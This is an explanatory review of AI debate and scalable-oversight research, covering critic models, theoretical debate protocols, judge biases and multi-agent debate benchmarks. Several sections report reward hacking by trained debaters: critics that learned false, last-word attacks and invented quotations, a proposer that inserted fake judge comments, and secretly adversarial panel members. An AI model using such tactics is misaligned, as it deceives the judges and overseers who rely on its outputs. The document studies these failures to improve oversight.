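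Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations after which a participant answered correctly even though the AI had initially been wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself, combined information from several questions, or both. Catching contradictions helps with a weak model, but it wouldn't work against an AI that was consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

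The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. They earned at least $17.50 per question. Half of them also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, for checking its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so simply accepting them would have been at least as accurate and much cheaper. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

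In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people were right less often when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Their explanation is that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer, which is in effect a selection rule. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. If the explanation is right, this kind of advantage depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't, and it will shrink as models improve.

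### Critiques written by people, by an AI and by both

A person can also help by removing an AI's mistakes from a longer piece of work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find faults in code. They compared critiques by paid contractors, by CriticGPT, and by contractors who edited a critique from CriticGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

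Other contractors graded the critiques without knowing who had written them. On code with errors that had occurred naturally, the results were:

| Critique written by | Completeness | Invented faults and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | lowest | fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | much higher | most |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | about the same as CriticGPT alone | in between |

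The team therefore did not achieve synergy on either measure, since its critiques were no more complete than the AI's and it invented more faults than people did. The overall ratings also suggest no synergy, since graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 62.8% of the time and the team's to the contractors' 60.4% of the time.

But the two measures conflict, because a longer list of complaints catches more real faults and also includes more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust CriticGPT to write longer or shorter critiques, but no setting matched the team's balance of completeness and accuracy, so the team was better than the AI alone for someone who needs both. The contractors contributed mainly by deleting CriticGPT's comments, which they did more often than adding their own.

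Filtering the critic's output can't add faults that the critic missed. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running the code. An early version of the critic didn't significantly help them, because it couldn't find the bugs either.

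## Whether attack or defence has the advantage in a debate

Neither attack nor defence has an advantage in every debate. A critic can help a judge by finding a real fault in an answer or mislead the judge by inventing one, and CriticGPT did both. In most of the experiments below, critics helped judges reject wrong answers when the critic was better than the judge at checking them. But critics trained to win also learned to attack right answers.

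### Four advantages that are easy to confuse

People who say that attacking is easier than defending may mean any of these:

- Truth over falsehood. In the lease case, the "no" debater could quote clause 31, and the "yes" debater had nothing in the lease that cancelled it.
- Critic over author. A programmer has to get all 200 lines of a program right, but a critic needs only one input that makes it fail.
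- Later speaker over earlier speaker. Suppose a debater claims in the last speech that the tenant signed a waiver. The opponent has no turn left in which to ask for the document.
- The side that can say more. A critic lists twenty objections in two minutes, and the author has two minutes to reply. The judge may believe the ones that the author doesn't get to, even if all twenty are false.

Debate as an oversight method depends on the advantage of truth. The other three can help a debater who is wrong, and they are easy to mistake for it. If a critic speaks last, writes the most and wins 70% of the time against answers that are 70% wrong, the win rate alone can't show why. An experiment has to separate the causes:

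| Advantage of | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Truth | Have the debaters swap sides on the same question |
| The critic | Count the critic's wins against right answers and wrong answers separately |
| The later speaker | Reverse the order, or have both sides write at the same time |
| The side that says more | Set the same word limit for both |

### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

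In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei conjectured that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. They reasoned that a liar has to defend a false claim wherever the opponent attacks it, and each defence may require another false claim.

For example, suppose Alice says that 1,024 receipts add up to £51,300, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge doesn't have time to add them all up, so Alice has to give one subtotal for the first 512 receipts and another for the rest, and the judge checks that the two add up to £51,300. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of the subtotals must be wrong too. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that subtotal in the same way.

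After ten rounds, one receipt is left. Alice says it is for £60, but the judge sees £50. The judge has done ten additions and read one receipt, instead of doing 1,023 additions. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given true subtotals all the way down, and the last receipt would have matched her claim whatever Bob picked. The honest side wins whether it attacks or defends, so the critic has no advantage here.

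The 2018 paper generalises this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. A judge with limited time who hears only one side can settle problems in the class NP, where a right answer comes with a short proof, such as a completed sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game with a limited number of moves. Writing down a reply to every possible line of play would take far too long, but a debate only has to follow one line. Most complexity theorists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

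The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge gets the last step right. The paper discusses ways this could fail. For example, if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. The paper also suggests that, above some threshold, the judge's performance stops being the main limit on debate.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras relaxed the assumption of perfect play. They designed a version of debate in which the honest debater needs only a practical amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more.

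### A flaw that nobody can find

Bob won the debate about receipts because he could work out which subtotal was wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described cases where the honest debater can't do this, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, and the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the flaw.

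For example, let N be the product of two secret prime numbers with 300 digits each. Alice claims that N is itself prime. She argues that no whole number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it, which would prove her claim. Her argument covers roughly 10³⁰⁰ numbers and is wrong about only one, the smaller of the two secret primes.

Bob knows that Alice is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding a divisor. But nobody knows a practical way to find the divisors of a number this large on an ordinary computer. So when Alice splits her range in half and says that neither half contains a divisor, Bob can't tell which half to challenge.

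It takes about 1,000 rounds of halving to get down to a single number. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of ending at the right one is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The judge divides N by the last number, finds a remainder, and sides with Alice.

Questioning Alice more closely wouldn't help, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. The judge also can't take Bob's word that there is a flaw, since a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument. (Bob could win this particular debate by explaining the quick test. The objection concerns questions for which the honest side has no explanation that the judge could follow.)

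One response is to let the judge decline to decide. Anthropic included this option in a debate format it described in 2023, so that a judge wouldn't have to choose when neither side had made a complete and convincing case. Alice then can't win with an argument that nobody can check. But the judge still doesn't get an answer, and a dishonest debater who is about to lose has a reason to make the debate confusing.

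### Replying with probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The critic, now called the estimator, no longer has to say where the flaw is:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
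4. The two repeat the process with that claim. In the last round, the judge decides whether the estimates are correct.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator can give each step a 99.9% probability of being true. To win, the prover would have to point to a step where this probability is clearly wrong, which it can't do. Not knowing where the flaw is now hurts the side that made the argument as much as the side that attacks it.

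This requires an assumption called stability, which means that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs all 1,000 steps of an argument to be true. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument holds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.99% per step, the probability is about 90%. The argument is unstable because the difference between 99.9% and 99.99%, which no judge could reliably detect, decides whether the conclusion is probably true. If any 500 true steps were enough, the same difference wouldn't change the conclusion.

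The guarantee covers only questions for which an honest prover can find a stable argument. For those questions, the honest debater can win with computing resources comparable to the dishonest debater's, according to the summary of the result in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). Li and Brown-Cohen (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, strengthen the result with a new protocol for the same class of problems, in which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The 2025 result holds for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Li and Brown-Cohen also prove that no protocol for these problems can do better if it can use human judges only by asking them questions and using their answers.

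It is unclear how many practical questions have stable arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also leaves for future work how to handle systematic errors by the human judge and information that debaters might hide in the smaller claims.

*When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, describes an early, unsuccessful attempt to train AI systems this way. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. On questions about long texts, the debaters either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information. This is some evidence that an incentive that is sound in theory may not be enough in practice. But the failure may not carry over to the 2025 protocol, because the estimator there is one of the two debaters, whereas in Guan and Hou's game it evaluates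 competing provers.

### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

All these protocols end with the judge answering a small question. If the judge makes random errors, repeating the question or asking several people will remove most of them. Systematic errors are worse, because the debaters choose where the debate ends. Suppose the judge of the receipts misreads every 7 as a 1, and one receipt in a hundred contains a 7. The judge would read a randomly chosen receipt correctly 99% of the time, but a dishonest Bob who knows about the weakness can challenge a correct total and steer every debate towards a receipt with a 7.

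Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues say in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have hardly examined the psychology of the human judgements that AI training relies on. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision, two of which bear directly on debate: people's judgement is biased and depends on context, and people can't verify claims beyond their expertise. The paper argues for more research and doesn't measure how often judges go wrong.

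Other researchers have the same worry. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that even professional judges make errors such as anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure they hear). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out what it would take to show that debate makes an AI system safe. The conditions include good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses changing parts of the protocol, such as when to consult the human, but describes this as only a partial remedy.

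A formal model in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) shows how little a debate may do for a weak judge. In the model, a debate always ends with the two sides still disagreeing. If the judge is too weak to tell which side is right, accuracy is close to

(1 − ε) / 2

where ε is a small chance that the judge picks neither side's answer. The model therefore gives a judge like this about even odds. It doesn't allow for a debate that narrows the dispute to something even a weak judge can check, which is what the earlier theory relies on.

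### Critics that may agree

How much a critic helps in practice depends on the critic and the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One AI model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was right.

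They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approved everything from a proposer with 60.8% accuracy would also be 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38. In June 2026 the same team added mathematics problems in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*:

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence (consultancy) | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
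|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
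| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

On logic and code, debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing to the gain from the critic's first message. The gain came mainly from catching errors, as judges in these three pairs approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. This pattern would be expected if the critic gives an advantage to the truth and not just to the attacking side. The size of the gain is less certain, since a simpler judge prompt cut it from 14.0 to 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pair on code.

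In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution, 0.68 when it also read a one-sided defence (consultancy), and 0.75 after a full debate. Debate therefore beat consultancy only because the defence had lowered the judge's score below the solution-only baseline.

Elasky and colleagues found that two things separated the successful critic-judge pairs on logic and code from the others. First, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. All the critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this wasn't enough if the judge could check just as well. Second, the judge had to treat the critique as a claim to check. In the successful pairs, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they gave after a critique or debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts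 without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

Elasky and colleagues call these conditions a hypothesis, since they studied only five pairs. There is also reason to doubt how much the checking protected judges. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The questions a critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were mostly agreeing with the critic without scrutiny. This is compatible with the evidence that judges checked, because the figures for checking cover only correct verdicts.

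A reader of the June update objected that the format was a "scaffolded grader" rather than real debate, because the critic had no reason to mislead anyone. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial. Their experiment shows how much a mostly sincere critic can help a judge, but not what happens when the critic benefits from winning.

### Speaking order and sincerity

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested the effects of speaking order and of arguing for one's own view. Four AI models debated 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each round of the sequential debates, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, and it had the last word. The judge favoured the second debater by a wide margin in five of the six pairings.

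The later speaker doesn't always benefit, though. The three small AI judges in the 2026 experiment on science and technology tended to favour the side that argued first. Experimenters therefore have to control for speaking order, whichever side they expect it to favour.

Carro and colleagues tested what each model "believed" by asking it every question five times and then again in different words. They kept only the questions on which all the models gave consistent answers. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for their own answer than against it. This fits the conjecture that lying is hard, since a liar also argues for something they think is false.

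This is weak support, however, because the questions had no known right answers and the judge already favoured some positions. On a given question, it chose the same position about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it. If the judge and the debaters mostly favoured the same positions, which is plausible for models trained on similar text, sincere arguments would win even if they were no better. When GPT-5 compared arguments directly, it rated the insincere ones clearer and more relevant.

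Debaters also didn't reliably choose the side they agreed with. When Carro and colleagues described to the models a judge with the opposite opinion, the models often switched to the judge's side. A debater that can choose its position may choose the one the judge already agrees with.

### What debaters learn when winning is rewarded

Training rewards debaters for finding the judge's weaknesses. This can lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to earn high marks without doing the task well. But in an early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, training debaters to win made the judge's verdicts more accurate. Those debates were about a text that the judge couldn't see, however, and the experimenters assigned the sides.

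Wells and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics in 2026. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections. *research update rl on debate games shows proposal accuracy* gives more detail on a project with the same design, in which the critic earned its reward whenever it persuaded the judge that a solution was wrong, and had the last word.

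After about 50 training steps in the longer debate format, the weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, began to reject many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, for example by saying that it failed to meet the standard of a complete proof. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first message and then attack in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on a stronger judge, but more slowly.

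The proposer improved anyway, and ended up more accurate than one trained by consultancy with the weaker judge. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and rewards those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepted 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it would reject most solutions, but correct ones would still score higher on average, so the proposer would keep learning to solve the problems. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from one run of each method, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts.

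Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind got better results from a similar game. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution in a limited number of words. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. In the baseline, Alice trained with the same judge but without Bob. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't use them in training in either case.

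In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She claimed that problems were flawed and inserted comments written as if they came from the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained these fake comments 30% of the way through training. With Bob as a critic, they didn't appear in late training, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

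That peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Without the right answers, nobody can tell when to stop training before accuracy falls.

Training didn't make Bob honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely did. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but also trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problem. In both projects, the reward trained the critic to attack. Most of these attacks failed to sway the judge in Google DeepMind's experiment, but they succeeded in the earlier project.

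Kenton and colleagues suggest that the difference arose partly because Wells and colleagues used questions their proposer could mostly answer before training, so the critic had few real errors to find. The DeepMind team also limited the length of critiques and used more capable models. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't known which mattered most.

The two groups also disagree on whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice did no better than the baseline. The progress report mentions unpublished work in which an untrained critic may have done better than a trained one. Kenton and colleagues also allowed draws, which resemble the undecided debates Anthropic had suggested, and found no improvement over the baseline.

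### A hidden adversary on a panel

An attacker can also be one of the judges. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) tested three-model panels in which some members secretly argued for wrong answers. On true-or-false claims, the panel's majority vote was right 73% of the time without an adversary, 57% with one and 37% with two.

Besides casting wrong votes, the adversaries used the discussion to pressure honest members into changing right answers to wrong ones, much as members of the AI panels described earlier gave way when they were in the minority. One of Stan and Napoletano's methods was right 73% of the time against two adversaries when it used the whole discussion, and 93% when it counted only the answers that members gave before any discussion.

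The method weights each member by its past record, which it can learn from about 25 questions with known answers. Its best version scored 81% with one adversary and 89% with two, but only 76% with none. A member that is nearly always wrong is useful once the others know it, because its support for an answer is evidence against that answer. This defence depends on the adversary behaving the same way during the 25 questions as it does later. An adversary that behaves well at first keeps a high weight until someone measures its record again.

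### What decides which side gains

When the judge can check a claim quickly, the side that is right benefits, whether it is attacking or defending. For example, if a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can run the program on that input. When checking is slow, the defender can hide a flaw in a long argument, and the attacker can make objections faster than anyone can examine them. If each objection takes ten minutes to check, a judge with an hour can check six and has to guess about the rest.

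Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Even a valid objection from Bob might not settle this, because a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. The judge might then need to solve the whole problem. Deciding only whether the reasoning was sound would be easier.

False objections do more damage as the defender gets better. On a question with two possible answers, let p be the share of the defender's answers that are right. Let h be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects after hearing the critic, and f the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The debate is more accurate than simply accepting the defender's answers only if

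(1 − p) × h > p × f

If the defender is right 60% of the time, h has to be more than 1.5 times f, rising to more than 9 times at 90% and more than 99 times at 99%. The same critic could therefore help with a mediocre defender but make things worse with an excellent one.

This calculation applies when a judge is choosing an answer to use. In training, it can be enough for the judge to reject wrong answers more often than right ones, as the proposer that improved despite frequent rejection shows.

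Length limits help stop a critic from winning by writing more. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a limit, Bob, the critic, wrote much longer critiques over time and won almost every debate. The judge tended to favour long critiques, much as AI persuaders who made more claims shifted people's views more. Limits of up to 150 words stabilised the game, but when the limit was close to 150, Bob began to use bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated again.

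These limits applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to Alice's solution, so they moved the advantage towards the defender. They also leave a critic little room to explain a subtle error, so a limit that prevents twenty false objections may also keep out a true one that needs 300 words.

A right of reply seems to matter most when the critic is trying to win and the judge can't tell when it is bluffing. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Bob then learned to bluff, inventing quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and a single critique. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals,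 but their critics had no reason to bluff.

A weak judge can't make up for this by trusting the more confident side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), pairs of AI models debated policy questions and privately stated how likely they were to win. Their average confidence rose from 73% to 83% over three rounds, although only one side could win. In 62% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more by the end.

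Truth may also be hard to convey to a judge that isn't good enough to recognise it. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob using the right answers, and he learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

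## Multi-agent systems compared with a single agent

A team of AI agents that discuss a question usually does better than one agent answering once. But in most tests, a single agent that uses the same amount of computation on repeated attempts does as well or better. The clearest exception is work that can be split into parts for agents to do separately.

### How multi-agent debate works

Du and colleagues introduced the usual version in 2023. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, describe it as follows:

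1. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer the question independently.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning, and then keeps or revises its own answer.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The system takes the most common final answer.

Suppose three agents work out the cost of a trip and answer £48, £52 and £52. The first agent's reasoning shows that the other two counted a fare twice, and both change their answers to £48. The discussion has corrected an error that a majority vote would have kept. But the first agent might instead switch to £52 to agree with the majority, and the group would lose its only right answer.

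Du and colleagues reported gains over a single agent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. The team of agents also made more attempts than the single agent, so the fair comparison is with self-consistency, which samples one model several times independently and takes the most common answer. The samples differ because the model's output is partly random.

### What counts as equal computation

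Three agents debating for three rounds write nine answers, so the simplest match is nine independent samples. But the agents also have to read one another's answers. Suppose the question takes up 200 tokens and each answer 300:

| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| One independent sample | 500 |
| Nine independent samples | 4,500 |
| Extra reading in the debate (six revisions, two answers each) | 3,600 |
| The whole debate | 8,100 |

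For the same 8,100 tokens, the single model could produce 16 samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the general formula. A debate among K agents for T rounds uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample (here 0.6). With three agents and three rounds, this is 9 + 12r, or 16.2. If the agents reread everything from all earlier rounds, it rises to about 25.

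Neither way of matching suits every purpose. A model reads tokens faster than it writes them, so counting all tokens equally overstates how long debate takes, while counting only written tokens understates it. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, debates produced about as much text as nine samples, but used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

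In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi and colleagues argue that most of the gain credited to debate comes from voting. They model debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value is the same as its present value. In this model, exchanging answers doesn't change how often an agent is right on average.

A simplified example shows why debate can leave an agent's average accuracy unchanged. An agent gives a weight of 6 to the right answer and 4 to a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads the answers of two other agents, each also right 60% of the time, and adds a weight of 1 for each answer it sees. On average this adds 1.2 to the right answer and 0.8 to the wrong one. The weights become 7.2 and 4.8, so the agent still has a 60% chance of being right. Any one debate may move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

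Voting raises accuracy, as it did for panels of people. If nine agents make independent mistakes and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time. Discussion can reduce this benefit, because agents that copy one another no longer make independent mistakes. If all nine end up repeating one agent's answer, the vote is no more accurate than that agent.

The example assumes that all the agents are equally accurate and that a wrong answer influences a reader as much as a right one. The second assumption is doubtful, since a correct explanation is often easier to accept than a mistaken one. In those cases, discussion should help.

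Choi and colleagues' results suggest that this help is limited. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's summary, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A vote on five agents' first answers scored 74.7%, but after the agents debated, they scored 71.5%. On average, the system would have been more accurate and used less compute if it had stopped before the debate.

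### When discussion can help

As with a critic's objections, a round of discussion helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Let c be the chance that an agent with a wrong answer changes to the right one, and s the chance that an agent with the right answer changes to a wrong one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that accuracy rises only while it is below

c / (c + s)

If c is 30% and s is 10%, this threshold is 75%. Agents that are right 60% of the time improve to 66% after one round, but agents that are right 85% of the time fall to 81%. (The formula treats c and s as constant, though in practice an agent is probably more likely to change its answer when more of the others disagree with it.)

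*PACE* lists three conditions under which discussion could beat independent samples:

- The agents have different information. If they all read the same question, no message can contain evidence that the others lack, although talking may still help them reason about what they have.
- An outside check, such as running a program's tests, stops agents from replacing right answers with wrong ones. If it catches every such change, s is zero and the threshold rises to 100%.
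- The agents are different models that make different mistakes. This also makes a simple vote among them more accurate, so the gain may not require any discussion.

These conditions don't guarantee a gain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the first with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one, so they had to pool what they knew to get the answer.

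The debating agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A vote of 30 separate samples, each based on one agent's partial information, scored only 1.0% with almost the same number of tokens. The debate did far better than the vote, but apparently not because the agents shared evidence. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases, and agents that received irrelevant messages from other problems scored higher, at 24.8%. One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%, using about 3% as many tokens as the debate. When one agent can hold all the information, splitting it among several creates a problem that they then have to solve through discussion.

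Ferreira and colleagues tested the third condition with teams of three different models. When the majority was wrong in the first round, mixed teams corrected the error 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But mixed teams scored 88.4% overall, while a vote over nine samples from the same three models scored 89.4% (a difference of −1.0 points, 95% interval −1.6 to −0.5). Mixed teams' higher correction rate may partly reflect the kind of errors they started with, because two weak models can outvote a strong one that already has the right answer.

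Giving the agents different personas didn't help either. Ferreira and colleagues told them to reason as characters such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. On three of the four tasks with fixed answers, teams with nearly identical personas scored 4 to 7 points lower than teams without personas. More varied personas recovered part of the loss.

### Tests with equal budgets

The main experiment by Ferreira and colleagues covered 23 openly available models, most of them small. They chose small models because the strongest ones already answer nearly all the questions in such tests correctly. Three agents debated for three rounds, and the comparison was a vote of nine samples:

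| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on every task except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. It lost this advantage against nine samples, tying on three tasks and doing significantly worse on common sense. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, almost all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers, and further rounds added nothing.

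Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that could affect other studies. Long debates sometimes exceeded the amount of text a model was set up to read, so parts of the discussion disappeared without warning. Debate appeared 1.8 points worse than sampling before they fixed this, and about equal afterwards.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) isolated the effect of reading other agents' answers. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in teams of ten identical agents, on difficult mathematics and science questions. In one condition, the agents debated for three rounds. In another, each agent reconsidered its own answer, also for three rounds, without seeing the other agents' answers. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was never more accurate.

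Conformity was part of the reason. In the worst configuration, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time. The teams also discarded right answers they already had. In one configuration, the share of questions with at least one right answer was 32.3 percentage points higher than the team's accuracy. Both figures are extremes. The agents also saw only shortened versions of one another's reasoning, so a team that shared full explanations might do better.

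Besides sampling repeatedly, a single agent can use more computation by reasoning for longer before it answers. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent systems equal budgets of thinking tokens, the tokens that a model writes as intermediate reasoning. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the single agent matched or beat debate at every meaningful budget. Across 96 comparisons, the multi-agent systems were 0.7 points behind on average. Half of those comparisons involved a method that *PACE* classifies as longer thinking by one agent. Without them, the multi-agent systems were 0.2 points ahead on average, so the result is best described as a tie.

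*PACE* separates these explanations by splitting a team's advantage over a single answer into three parts:

- what a vote gains by using as many samples as there are agents
- what the vote gains from further samples, up to the number of tokens the team used
- what remains, which is the effect of coordination

The third part is negative if the team does worse than the larger vote. In the paper's own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored 56.7% on a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions, while a vote of 16 samples scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. The estimated effect of coordination was −1.5 points, with an interval from −6.5 to 3.5, so a modest benefit is still possible. Debate also made wrong answers look more reliable, since the agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. The experiment provides little evidence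 about longer thinking, because the model had no thinking mode and wrote no more when told to think further.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-analysed nine published studies. In 53 of the 123 cases where a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, it showed no advantage over repeated sampling. Across 474 comparisons with sampling or another matched resource, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better in 74% of the comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't describe the whole literature.

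Debate can gain and lose many correct answers even when its average effect is near zero. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared debate between two agents with a vote of three samples. On 300 questions that required combining several facts, debate with Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 47 questions that the vote had got wrong, but missed 37 that the vote had got right. Perfectly predicting when to debate would have given a score of 56.0%, compared with 43.7% for always debating and 40.3% for always voting.

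Disagreement among the samples gives some indication of when to debate:

| The three samples | Questions | Gained by debate | Lost by debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agreed | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differed | 74 | 16 | 2 |

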